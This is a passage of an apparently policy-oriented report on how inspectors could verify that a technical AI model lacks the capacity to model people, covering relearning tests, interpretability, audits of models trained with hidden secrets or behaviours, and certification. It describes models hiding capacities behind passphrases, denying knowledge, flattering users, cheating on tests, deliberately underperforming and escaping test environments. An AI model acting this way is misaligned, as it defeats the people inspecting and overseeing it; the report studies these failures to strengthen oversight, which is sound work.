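The third is the hardest to obtain. Kaleem could make a model ignorant of an invented person by leaving out a few sentences, but no one knows which sentences to leave out to keep a model from learning that people can hold false beliefs. A model trained only on simulated physics might lack theory of mind, but it would learn it slowly because it would have to learn English first. An engineering model that already knew English would learn faster, and so would seem to have the capacity already. The control has to match the inspected model in everything except the capacity, and researchers can't confirm that it does without a test for the capacity.

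Training controls would also take a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two chips to fine-tune a model on 305 million tokens. Training the model from scratch took 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. An agreement might provide a few public controls in several sizes, but these would be a poor match for a developer's model if its design is unusual.

Fine-tuning would also have to teach theory of mind and not just the test. The small models that Lu and colleagues trained on template questions may have improved mainly by learning shortcuts. An inspector could fine-tune on stories about moved objects and test on software histories in which one programmer hasn't seen another's change. A second copy of the model would train on material with the same wording and length but no minds in it, such as servers with outdated records. The difference between the two copies'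 scores would be better evidence than either score alone:

gain from training on minds = score after stories about people − score after matched stories without people

Even this is imperfect, because a story about an outdated server may teach some of the same skill.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the copy with the hidden ability reaches the target after 0.2 million tokens and the never-taught control after 60 million. If the inspected model needs 0.3 million, that would strongly suggest the ability was suppressed, contrary to the developer's claim. If it needs 50 million, the result would fit the developer's claim, though it would also fit an unusually persistent form of suppression. A result of 3 million would be largely inconclusive, because the model might have a suppressed ability that is slow to return, or it might have learned related skills from computer code.

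### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can also gain an ability without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could read the biology they didn't know.

Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of forbidden text. It kept the models from using the abstracts and worked well together with filtering. But none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached.

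Whether this should count as having the capacity depends partly on what the prompt contributes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased if it can't. This is sensible for a password, because ten random tokens can't teach a model psychology. If they turn it into a good judge of people, the ability was already in the weights. But a 300-page textbook may have supplied the ability itself.

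An inspector could test whether a model learned from a prompt or already had the capacity by giving the same prompt to the never-taught control. If both models improve equally, they probably learned from the prompt, but if only the inspected model improves, it probably already had some of the capacity. This again requires a good control, though a less exact match might be enough for short prompts.

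The danger may be smaller for theory of mind than the biology result suggests. Each abstract contained the answer, so the model only had to find it. A psychology textbook wouldn't contain the answer to a new story about where Sally will look for her sandwich, so a model would have to apply the textbook's general account of false beliefs. A system trained to apply unfamiliar specifications to new machines might be quite good at this, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test anything similar.

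There is a good argument against counting what a model learns from a long prompt. Engineers want a system that can read an unfamiliar manual and use it correctly. If the same skill lets the system learn about people from a psychology textbook, a rule against learning about people this way would forbid the most valuable technical models along with the dangerous ones.

A person deceived by the system is harmed just as much if its knowledge of people came from a prompt rather than from its weights. The most practical approach may be to judge the weights using short prompts that contain little information about people, and to limit separately what users and search tools may feed the model. Operators could enforce those limits only on computers they control. Anyone who copied the weights could add a textbook about people to the prompt, so inspectors should also measure what the model can do with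 one.

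## Looking inside the model

If a model keeps track of where Sally thinks her sandwich is, it must hold that information somewhere in its activations, even if training has made it give the wrong answer. The chess model Maia-2 still represented that a queen was threatened when it was about to leave the queen in danger. An inspector who has the weights can therefore look for a model of people in the calculation, without first finding a prompt that brings it out. Researchers call this interpretability.

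A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. An inspector can read or change any activation, but it is hard to know what the activations mean.

### What each tool requires of the inspector

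To use a probe to look for representations of characters' beliefs, an inspector would write a few thousand stories, label each with what a character believes, record the model's activations on each story, and train the probe to predict the labels from those activations. The inspector has to know beforehand what property to look for, how to express it in a format the model can process, and roughly which layers and tokens to examine.

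Two controls guard against misleading scores. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, as Karvonen did in his chess experiment. The other is to shuffle the labels, so that there is nothing real to learn. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used the second control in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, with short texts in which an object has one color in reality and another in a painting, a dream or somebody's belief. Their probes recovered the second color 69% to 84% of the time, depending on the kind of context, compared with 25% to 27% when the labels were shuffled, which is about the rate expected from guessing among four colors.

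Even a probe that passes both controls may have found information that the model never uses. Researchers test for use with an intervention. They run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, copy some activations from the second run (the donor) into the first, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Copying everything at a token may change too much at once, so they often swap only a few directions in the activations:

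new activations = old activations + P × (donor activations − old activations)

where P keeps only the chosen directions. For this the inspector needs carefully matched texts and a definite prediction about the answer.

Interventions need controls too. When Steele and colleagues swapped one hand-picked direction in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, the answer switched in 58.3% of cases, but swapping a random direction switched it equally often. A search algorithm then found a single direction that switched the answer in 88.3% of cases and a set of four that always did. However, a search with enough freedom can find directions that force the answer even though the model doesn't normally use them. Deleting the directions during an ordinary run and seeing whether the model loses the ability is a good check for this.

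An inspector can use a sparse autoencoder without naming a property in advance. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time:

activations = (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + … + error

People or another language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. An inspector could search the labels for anything about mistaken beliefs. But the inspector still has to supply texts that make the model use the capacity, and a feature labeled "outdated record" might actually track what people believe.

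The last tool is circuit tracing. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network that is sufficient to produce a particular behavior. A circuit consists of components such as attention heads and the connections between them. Testing connections one by one would take too long, so researchers use gradients, which also guide training, to estimate the effects of all the connections at once. The inspector must already have a behavior to explain. If a technical model fails every false-belief test, the inspector has no behavior to trace, so this tool is better for explaining a capacity than for discovering one.

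### How a language model tracks a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of theory of mind inside a language model. It uses simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other did. The model has to output what a character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if the character couldn't know. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with sets of 80 stories for which it had answered correctly. The paper also studies models with 14 billion and 405 billion weights.

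The researchers found that the model repeatedly uses an operation they call a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference next to information it may need later, and another copy at the point in the text where it needs that information. An attention head then matches the two copies and fetches the information. A numbered cloakroom ticket works similarly, with one half on the coat and the other kept by the owner.

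Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. These marks for the characters and containers are in place by layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which also carries its own mark as the second drink. This information sits there in layers 33 to 38.
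3. It also copies the marks for Carla and the cup from the question to the last token. Attention matches them with the marks stored at "coffee" and brings back the mark "second drink", which the last token holds in layers 34 to 52.
4. A further lookback, between layers 52 and 56, uses that mark to find the second drink and fetch the word "coffee".

The best evidence for this sequence is a wrong answer the model gave in an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea, then copied activations at the last token from that story into the original one. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations evidently contained only "first drink", and the first drink in the original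 story is beer.

If a story says that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model uses one more lookback. It attaches a marker to that sentence, and between layers 24 and 31 later tokens use the marker to retrieve information about Bob. In those layers, copying activations for only the sentence or only the later tokens had no effect, but copying both did, as expected if the marker on the sentence has to match a copy held by the later tokens. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieves, because their stories had only two characters.

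### Where the model separates belief from reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (July 2026) investigated how a model keeps a character's belief apart from the truth. The model read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then had to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the actual cup. The main interventions used Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5.

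Steele and colleagues found that the model stores blue, the color Anna believes the cup to be, and red, its real color, in the same kind of "slot", a small set of directions at the color word. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about the real cup, with 87% to 95% of their original effect. Random directions had about 3% of that effect.

The model separates belief from reality at the end of the question, where a "router" selects either the real color or the one Anna believes. To show this, Steele and colleagues copied the router from a text about a different object in a third color. In every test case, the model switched from the real color to the believed one and never gave the third color, so the copy had transferred the selection rather than the color. A separate router selects reality, and neither router had more than 28% of the other's effect.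 When the researchers deleted the belief router from OLMo-2 during ordinary runs, correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero. Deleting random directions made almost no difference.

A belief can enter the slot because the text states it or because the model infers it from what the character saw. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters the character had watched, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. In the base models, directions trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of their original effect.

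An inspector could easily have missed this. A probe at the color word distinguished beliefs from facts with 100% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though the slot at that word does not select between them. An inspector who intervened only at the color word would have concluded that the model doesn't separate belief from reality at all. The experiments used only a few templates, with mostly colors as answers, and did not test whether a model can predict what somebody will do. One secondary control also failed on the Qwen models.

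In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues found that models use much the same router for other contexts. They trained directions to select a value in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and then applied them to others, such as yesterday, a painting or a belief. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect in the original context, the average effect was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. They had decided beforehand to count 0.7 as evidence of a shared mechanism, a threshold that two of the three models only just met. Belief did not stand out as separate from the other contexts.

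### Overlap with pragmatic reasoning

People also need theory of mind for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026), Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tested whether language models use the same components for theory of mind and pragmatics. Across 48 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68.

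They then used a method from brain imaging to look inside 20 of the models, comparing activations on stories that require theory of mind with activations on similar stories that don't, such as one about an out-of-date printed bus schedule. They zeroed the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of all units. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the least responsive units. The table gives the estimated drop in scores, with 95% intervals.

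| Task | Drop after removing the selected units | Additional drop compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

On the log-odds scale that such regressions normally use, a drop of 0.25 would take a score of 70% down to about 64.5%. A drop of 0.06 would lower it by little more than one percentage point. Most of the damage therefore came from removing units, regardless of which ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than general language ability, but the data did not clearly support this. Only three of their eight ways of selecting units drove the main result, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

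An additional test in 13 of the models is more important for inspectors. The researchers selected units that responded to stories about minds, then removed them. For most ways of selecting the units, this did the most damage to entity tracking, which here meant tracking which box contains which object, so the models relied on these units at least as much for that task as for the stories.

### Why finding the parts would not prove a violation

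These experiments suggest that language models track beliefs largely with machinery for tracking anything that can have different values in different contexts. Technical work involves many such cases, such as servers with outdated records and valves that aren't in the position an operator commanded. Prakash and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a network trained only on symbolic programs learned to bind values to variables, so at least some of this machinery can develop without any text about people. A technical model may well contain most of the parts needed to track beliefs, and their presence would not be a violation.

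A model can have these parts without being able to use them reliably. Qwen2.5-3B has the shared router, which can select a belief that the text states, but the model was unreliable at inferring a belief from what a character saw. Although it scored 87% on that task, its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last, which suggests that it often just repeated the last color mentioned.

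Finding that the parts are missing would be more informative, since a model without them could hardly track beliefs in this way. But such a model would probably also have trouble following a computer program, so inspectors are unlikely to get this result from a useful technical model.

This reading could be wrong. All the models in the belief experiments learned from ordinary text, and they may have developed the shared machinery because that text is full of people who disagree, remember and imagine. Researchers could test this by training a model on technical material alone. The case for shared machinery would be much weaker if that model had no such router, or if a little fine-tuning couldn't make its router select beliefs. The case would also be weaker if researchers could delete a model's belief tracking without harming its ability to track outdated records.

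*Mechanist* (2026) reports one candidate for a part that deals specifically with beliefs: "belief heads", attention heads that a model uses when a character's belief conflicts with a fact the model knows. In Pythia-1B, these heads developed during pretraining at about the same time as the ability to reason about beliefs, and similar heads appear in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo. If a model could still handle paintings, past states and offline servers with these heads disabled, inspectors would have something fairly specific to look for. If disabling them also damaged those abilities, that would be further evidence that the model uses the same machinery for beliefs and for these other cases.

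### Why finding nothing proves little

A search that finds no model of people is weak evidence that none exists. A probe trained to detect false beliefs won't detect an estimate of how patient the user is, because its training data had no labels for patience. A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of features and leaves part of the activations unexplained. The inspector can measure the size of this error term but not what information it contains. If the model rarely used a capacity on the autoencoder's training texts, that capacity may have no feature of its own.

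The information may also be in a form that the tool can't read. Suppose a network gives two activations the same sign if Ben has seen a change and opposite signs if he hasn't. Each activation is positive half the time in both cases:

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has seen the change | + | + |
| Ben has seen the change | − | − |
| Ben has not seen the change | + | − |
| Ben has not seen the change | − | + |

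No weighted sum of the two activations can separate the first two rows from the last two, so a linear probe will fail. A more flexible probe could separate them, but it might also compute what Ben knows from other facts in the activations, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model itself does. Information spread thinly over thousands of activations is also hard to find, particularly with few examples.

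Even a perfect tool would miss the capacity if the inspector never gave the model an input that activates it, such as a secret passphrase. As with behavioral tests, a null result is stronger evidence if the same tools detect theory of mind in a reference model that has it, but they could still miss it in the inspected model if the two models represent beliefs differently.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

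Researchers have measured how well these tools work by training models to hide information and then trying to uncover it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They were able to recover the word both by prompting the model and by using interpretability methods.

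*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, covers harder cases. One resembles what an inspector of technical models would look for. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions with answers that suited a user of one gender. The training data never stated the gender, and the model also learned to deny knowing it. A second, smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the user's gender.

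Information from sparse autoencoders, and from a method that reads likely output words from a model's middle layers, generally helped the auditor. The same information from the original model, which had no secret, did not help it identify the gender. Prompting worked better than either method. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue, the auditor identified the gender and a hidden instruction more than 90% of the time each. Interpretability did less well partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of the secret.

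Cywiński and colleagues also found that their earlier results for the secret word were inflated. In a previous draft, they had fine-tuned the model only on material related to the secret, which left unusually clear traces in its activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, interpretability became less effective. Their auditors also had a big advantage over a real inspector, because they knew what kind of secret to look for and had only two possible genders to choose from.

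The auditor didn't have this advantage in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or trying to make them emotionally attached. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only converse with the model. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

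Interpretability tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly less successful on average with the models trained most effectively to hide their behavior. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but in one case they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. In that case, the autoencoder features pointed to government regulation, and the agent then found that the model was biased against regulating AI. Automated prompting found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

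Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent with good evidence often didn't reach the right conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out what they meant. An inspector might similarly see a feature about outdated records and not realize that the model also uses that feature for people.

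These success rates give an idea of how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one technical model in five has a hidden capacity to model people, and that an audit never accuses an innocent model. Then

chance that a model which passes is hiding something = 0.2 × miss rate / (0.2 × miss rate + 0.8)

The best tool in *AuditBench* missed 42% of hidden behaviors. If a tool missed hidden capacities at the same rate, finding nothing would lower the chance that a model has one from 20% to 9.5%. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would lower the chance only to about 16%. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

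The tools might rank differently for technical models. The most successful prompts relied on the model's ability to write ordinary prose, and a system that only designs circuits may be unable to put information about its user into words. Interpretability might be more useful there simply because the alternatives are worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also point to an earlier contest in which auditors with only query access failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. An inspector whose technical model has failed every test of theory of mind is in a similar position.

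### What formal proofs can establish

A mathematical proof would avoid the risk that testing misses some inputs. Suppose part of a network computes 2a − b, where a and b can each be any number between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −1 and 2, and we can know this without trying particular values. A verification program carries such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range stays within a safe limit, the property being checked holds for every input considered.

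But the ranges tend to become too wide. If a later layer subtracts *a* from itself, the true answer is always zero, but a program that tracks only the range of each term, 0 to 1, will compute a range of −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers until the final range gives almost no information. More careful methods track how the quantities are related, but they need much more computation.

In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used such methods on small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each had five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. The researchers proved that most of these networks would never indicate that the way was clear if another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Others have since proved, for image classifiers with up to millions of weights, that tiny changes to a given picture can't change its label. Researchers have also proved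 minimum accuracies for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers.

A model with 500 billion weights is tens of millions of times larger than the aircraft networks. The aircraft proofs also depended on an exact description of the situation by distance, angle and speed, and no one has a comparable description of every text that involves a person's false belief. With current methods, an inspector might prove something about a small component or a narrow set of inputs, but not that a large technical model lacks theory of mind.

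## What an agreement could certify by combining the checks

Nobody can currently prove that a large model lacks the capacity to model people, so an inspector has to combine evidence from several checks that fail in different ways.

| Check | Access the inspector needs | What a clean result supports | Main way to be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data audit | The whole corpus, including fine-tuning data and grades | The declared data contains little open discussion of people | Technical text teaches the capacity anyway, or the declared data is incomplete | About 1% of training compute, plus some 75 hours to read 15,000 passages |
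| Provenance attestation | Training records, checkpoints and hardware for reruns | The declared run probably produced these weights | A small undeclared dataset sits in a segment that nobody reran | From 0.3% to a quarter of training compute, depending on segment length |
| Behavioral tests | Queries | The model fails stated tasks that a reference model passes | The model hides the capacity, or shows it only after an unusual prompt | Little computing, but a lot of time to write new problems |
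| Relearning tests | A copy of the weights and a matched control model | Known fine-tuning methods did not restore the capacity quickly | Poor settings, or a model trained to resist fine-tuning | Hours or days of fine-tuning, and perhaps a full training run for the control |
| Interpretability | Weights and activations | Tools that find the capacity in a reference model found nothing here | The capacity was inactive, or in a form the tools can't read | Mostly specialists' time, with no reliable estimate |

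The cost figures come from small models and worked examples, so they could be quite wrong for a leading developer's model.

### How the checks cover one another's gaps

Behavioral tests and interpretability will probably both miss a capacity that the developer hid behind a passphrase. An audit of the training corpus may still find the data that produced that capacity, if attestation has shown that the corpus is complete.

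A model could learn about false beliefs from millions of permitted bug fixes. Its developer would pass both the audit and the attestation, having followed the rules, but good behavioral tests might expose the capacity within a few hours.

A data audit and an attestation should count as one check, because the audit is worthless if the developer trained on something else. Baker and colleagues similarly consider a whole inspection regime only as strong as its weakest necessary part, since a cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely. If an inspector is almost certain to notice a thousand novels in the declared corpus but has a 26% chance of finding an undeclared segment, a cheating developer will put the novels in the undeclared segment.

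Baker and colleagues also point out that a rule covering 90% of a large model's training data is easier to verify than one covering all of it, because breaking the stricter rule may take very little computing. A ban on text about people is close to the stricter rule.

Some failures affect several checks at once. If the developer submits one set of weights and uses another, the behavioral tests, relearning tests and interpretability work may all be accurate but describe the wrong model. Only comparing the hashes of the two sets would reveal the substitution.

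### How much confidence two passes give

Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspector starts out thinking a developer is as likely to be compliant as not. The inspector has two checks, and each passes 95% of compliant models and 20% of violators. If their errors are independent, about 90% of compliant models (0.95 × 0.95) and 4% of violators (0.20 × 0.20) pass both. By Bayes' rule,

P(compliant | two passes) = 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.04) ≈ 96%

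If the two checks always err together, every model that passes one also passes the other, and the second check adds nothing:

P(compliant | two passes) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

Most real pairs of checks probably fall between these cases. If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 93% of compliant models and 12% of violators pass both, so the inspector can be about 89% confident that a model that passes both is compliant. Adding more checks of the same kind raises confidence less than adding independent ones. Passing five independent checks would raise it above 99.9%, but passing five that always err together would leave it at 83%.

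The assumption that each check passes only 20% of violators may be optimistic. The best tool in *AuditBench* missed 42% of hidden behaviors. If each check passed that share of violators, a model that passed two independent checks would comply with only about 84% probability.

The checks are likely to have correlated errors because each depends on somebody's list of what counts as knowledge of people. If the list omits estimating how carefully an engineer reads a drawing, the data classifier won't flag text that teaches it, the test writers won't write problems about it, and the probes won't have labels for it. Behavioral and relearning tests may also score the model on the same problems, so a format the model can't read would spoil both.

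A dishonest developer can increase the correlation between the checks' misses by running every published check in private and changing the model until it passes them all. The violating models that reach the inspector will then tend to be those that every check misses.

Before relying on the checks, inspectors could measure this correlation by training 100 models with hidden knowledge of people and counting how many each check misses and how many both miss. If each misses 20 and both miss 4, their errors look independent. If both miss 18, the second check adds little, because it catches only 2 of the 20 models that the first misses. The true overlap could be larger than measured, because a developer might hide a capacity in a way that none of the 100 models represents.

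An agreement could also add evidence that fails for reasons unrelated to those that make the technical checks fail. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the outcome depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. But staff loyalty doesn't affect whether a probe can read an activation, so a whistleblower program may catch a deliberate violation that all the technical checks miss.

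### Four possible certificates

Nobody can know enough to sign a certificate of "no human model", though governments might like that certificate most because the public would understand it. If inspectors signed one and a researcher later found even a harmless estimate of somebody's skill in the certified model, the finding would discredit the inspectors.

Inspectors can honestly certify that they found no capacity to model humans under the stated tests. The value of that claim depends on the tests, so the certificate would need to list them, along with the reference model's scores.

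The claim "relearning cost above a threshold" also covers what someone might do to the weights after the inspection. Inspectors can report only that their own attempts to restore the capacity failed, so the certificate should name the methods they tried.

A certificate that an "approved process" produced the weights is like an organic label, which mainly covers how food was grown, not what is in it. Honest developers would find this certificate the easiest to earn, because they control their data and code but not everything a network learns from them. It would protect them if a model picked up a capacity by accident, but it would do little to reassure a government that cares about what the model can do.

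An agreement could combine the last three in a single statement:

> We examined the weights with hash H on the dates below. On new problems in each listed category, the model scored below the agreed limit, and the reference model scored above it. No copy of the model reached the reference model's score after fine-tuning on up to T tokens by the listed methods. We reran n randomly chosen training segments, and all matched the developer's records. We do not certify that the weights contain no model of people.

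Certification based on the combined checks would support letting the model design turbines in a monitored data center. It wouldn't justify ending human review of the designs, because the model might still have learned what its reviewers tend to overlook. It also wouldn't justify publishing the weights, since anyone could then fine-tune them for as long as they liked.

### Retesting after updates

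A strict agreement would void the certificate after each update, so a developer who updates a model every week would need a full inspection every week. A less demanding agreement would require the developer to prove which data went into a small update, and the inspectors to run a short set of new tests. The inspectors would still repeat the full inspection at intervals. Baker and colleagues suggest setting such intervals by the amount of training compute or by performance on benchmarks.

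The agreement should count all the training since the last full inspection, because small updates can add up. If the relearning threshold is 100 million tokens, six updates of 20 million each would together exceed it. A certificate should also eventually expire even if the weights haven't changed, because researchers may find better ways to bring out hidden abilities.

Repeated inspections give violators more chances to pass. If a violator has a 20% chance of passing each time and submits five different versions, the chance that at least one passes is

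1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Inspectors should therefore record every failed submission and treat a pass after several failures with suspicion. They should also ask whether the developer made a real correction, such as removing a batch of novels from the data and training again, or only fine-tuned the model on the failed questions.

### False accusations

Honest developers will also sometimes fail inspections. If a compliant model has a 95% chance of passing and the developer submits an update every month, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 46%, assuming the results are independent.

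The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models violate the agreement and that inspectors use the two independent checks from the example above. If they accuse every developer whose model fails at least one check, they will accuse 48 violators and about 93 honest developers. If they accuse only those whose models fail both, they will accuse 32 violators and two or three honest developers, but miss 18 violators. If the checks always err together, inspectors will accuse 40 violators and 47 or 48 honest developers under either rule.

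A single failure should therefore lead to another examination before any accusation. A second team could write its own problems, add control problems that don't involve people, and look for a shortcut that would explain the score. After false alarms like the one at Menzingen, inspectors should be able to report a result as unexplained without calling it a breach.

The accused developer needs to see enough of the evidence to respond to it, but could train its next model on any test problems it sees. Inspectors could release the problems used in a disputed test and never use them again. Neutral experts could examine the rest in private.

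The European Union already has a procedure with some of these protections. Its AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes the detailed rules, which took effect on August 10, 2026, and cover a developer's written observations on preliminary findings, access to the case file, protection of confidential information, and time limits.

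It would also help to separate the people who test a model from those who punish its developer. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency reports apparent breaches and mostly leaves enforcement to states. States could then choose a response, which might be retraining if the capacity arose by accident or sanctions if the developer hid it.

### Easier rules

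If governments decide that a rule about what weights contain is too hard to verify, they could accept a simpler rule that covers the danger less well.

An agreement could allow training only in simulated or formal environments, such as chess, circuit simulators and proof checkers. The model would generate its own data, as AlphaZero did, so inspectors could examine the environment's code instead of a trillion tokens of text. They might also be able to compute the run's random seed from a hash of that code, which would make the run harder to fake. This looks like the best of the easier rules for fields with good simulators, but it would exclude fields that depend on measurements and written reports, including much of chemistry, medicine and materials science. Inspectors would still have to check the simulator for models of people, since a traffic simulator, for example, needs some model of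 how drivers behave.

Governments could instead bar natural-language input. A developer could give a model a vocabulary of mathematical symbols and circuit parts, which inspectors could check in minutes. Users could no longer paste in a psychology textbook, but they also couldn't paste in an equipment manual or describe a problem in a sentence, and the model couldn't learn from scientific papers. The rule also wouldn't entirely prevent a model from learning to model humans, as Karvonen's chess model shows.

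A cap on the number of weights would be even easier to check, but it wouldn't distinguish engineering ability from psychological ability. Steele and colleagues found the mechanism for representing beliefs separately from reality in models with about 3 billion weights. A cap low enough to exclude those models would also exclude most useful technical models.

A related option is to cap the computing used in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitoring for those above 10^22. Their aim is to prevent AI far more capable than people, so they don't offer the cap as a test for human models. A common estimate of training compute is

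operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

By this estimate, training each of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. The agreement would require monitoring of a run that size but would allow runs more than 40 times as large. A model trained on ordinary text within that limit could learn a great deal about people.

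Scher and colleagues also want to ban any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. That would make secret pretraining much harder. But O'Brien and colleagues needed only two chips for their fine-tuning, so someone could still add knowledge of people to a stolen technical model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms steadily increase what developers can achieve with the same computing power.

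The last option is to regulate deployment instead of the weights. A government could require operators to run technical models in monitored data centers, screen what users type, and keep the models away from work such as sales and political campaigns. Inspectors could check compliance with logs and test purchases. The rule would not help if somebody stole the weights or if a model misled its own developer's engineers.

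### Institutions that could use the checks

As of December 2026, none of the main arrangements for overseeing advanced AI restricts what a model may know about people, but some give outsiders access that inspectors of technical models would need.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A summary might show that a developer trained on novels, but an inspector can't search the summary for false-belief stories.

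The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes the power to evaluate models, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. These powers may be used only to assess compliance with the AI Act or investigate systemic risks. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, under the draft rules, access could also include model weights and permission to inspect and modify a model. With that access, experts could run relearning tests and read activations as well as ask questions.

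The Commission's AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests to developers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

It isn't clear how far these powers apply before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes a dispute that began after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and legal experts doubted that it covered these incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. The Commission might therefore have no power over a technical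 model that never left its developer's offices.

The EU rules closest to a restriction on human modeling govern how AI is used. As Legal 500 notes, the EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools. A developer can comply with both bans while holding weights that are very good at predicting people.

Data protection law covers personal data, which is different from data that could teach a model about human psychology. A novel about invented people may contain a great deal of psychology and no personal data, while a phone number is personal data, but a model learns nothing from it about what its owner believes. Developers' records may be too poor to show even whether their training data contains personal data, which is a simpler question. The National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance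 of Generative AI Foundation Model* summarizes a two-year program by Britain's data protection regulator, which found that many developers don't sufficiently understand whether theirs does.

The United States relies on voluntary commitments from companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, single-page document. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. A company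 could ask its auditor to test for theory of mind, but the accord doesn't require this. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation in October.

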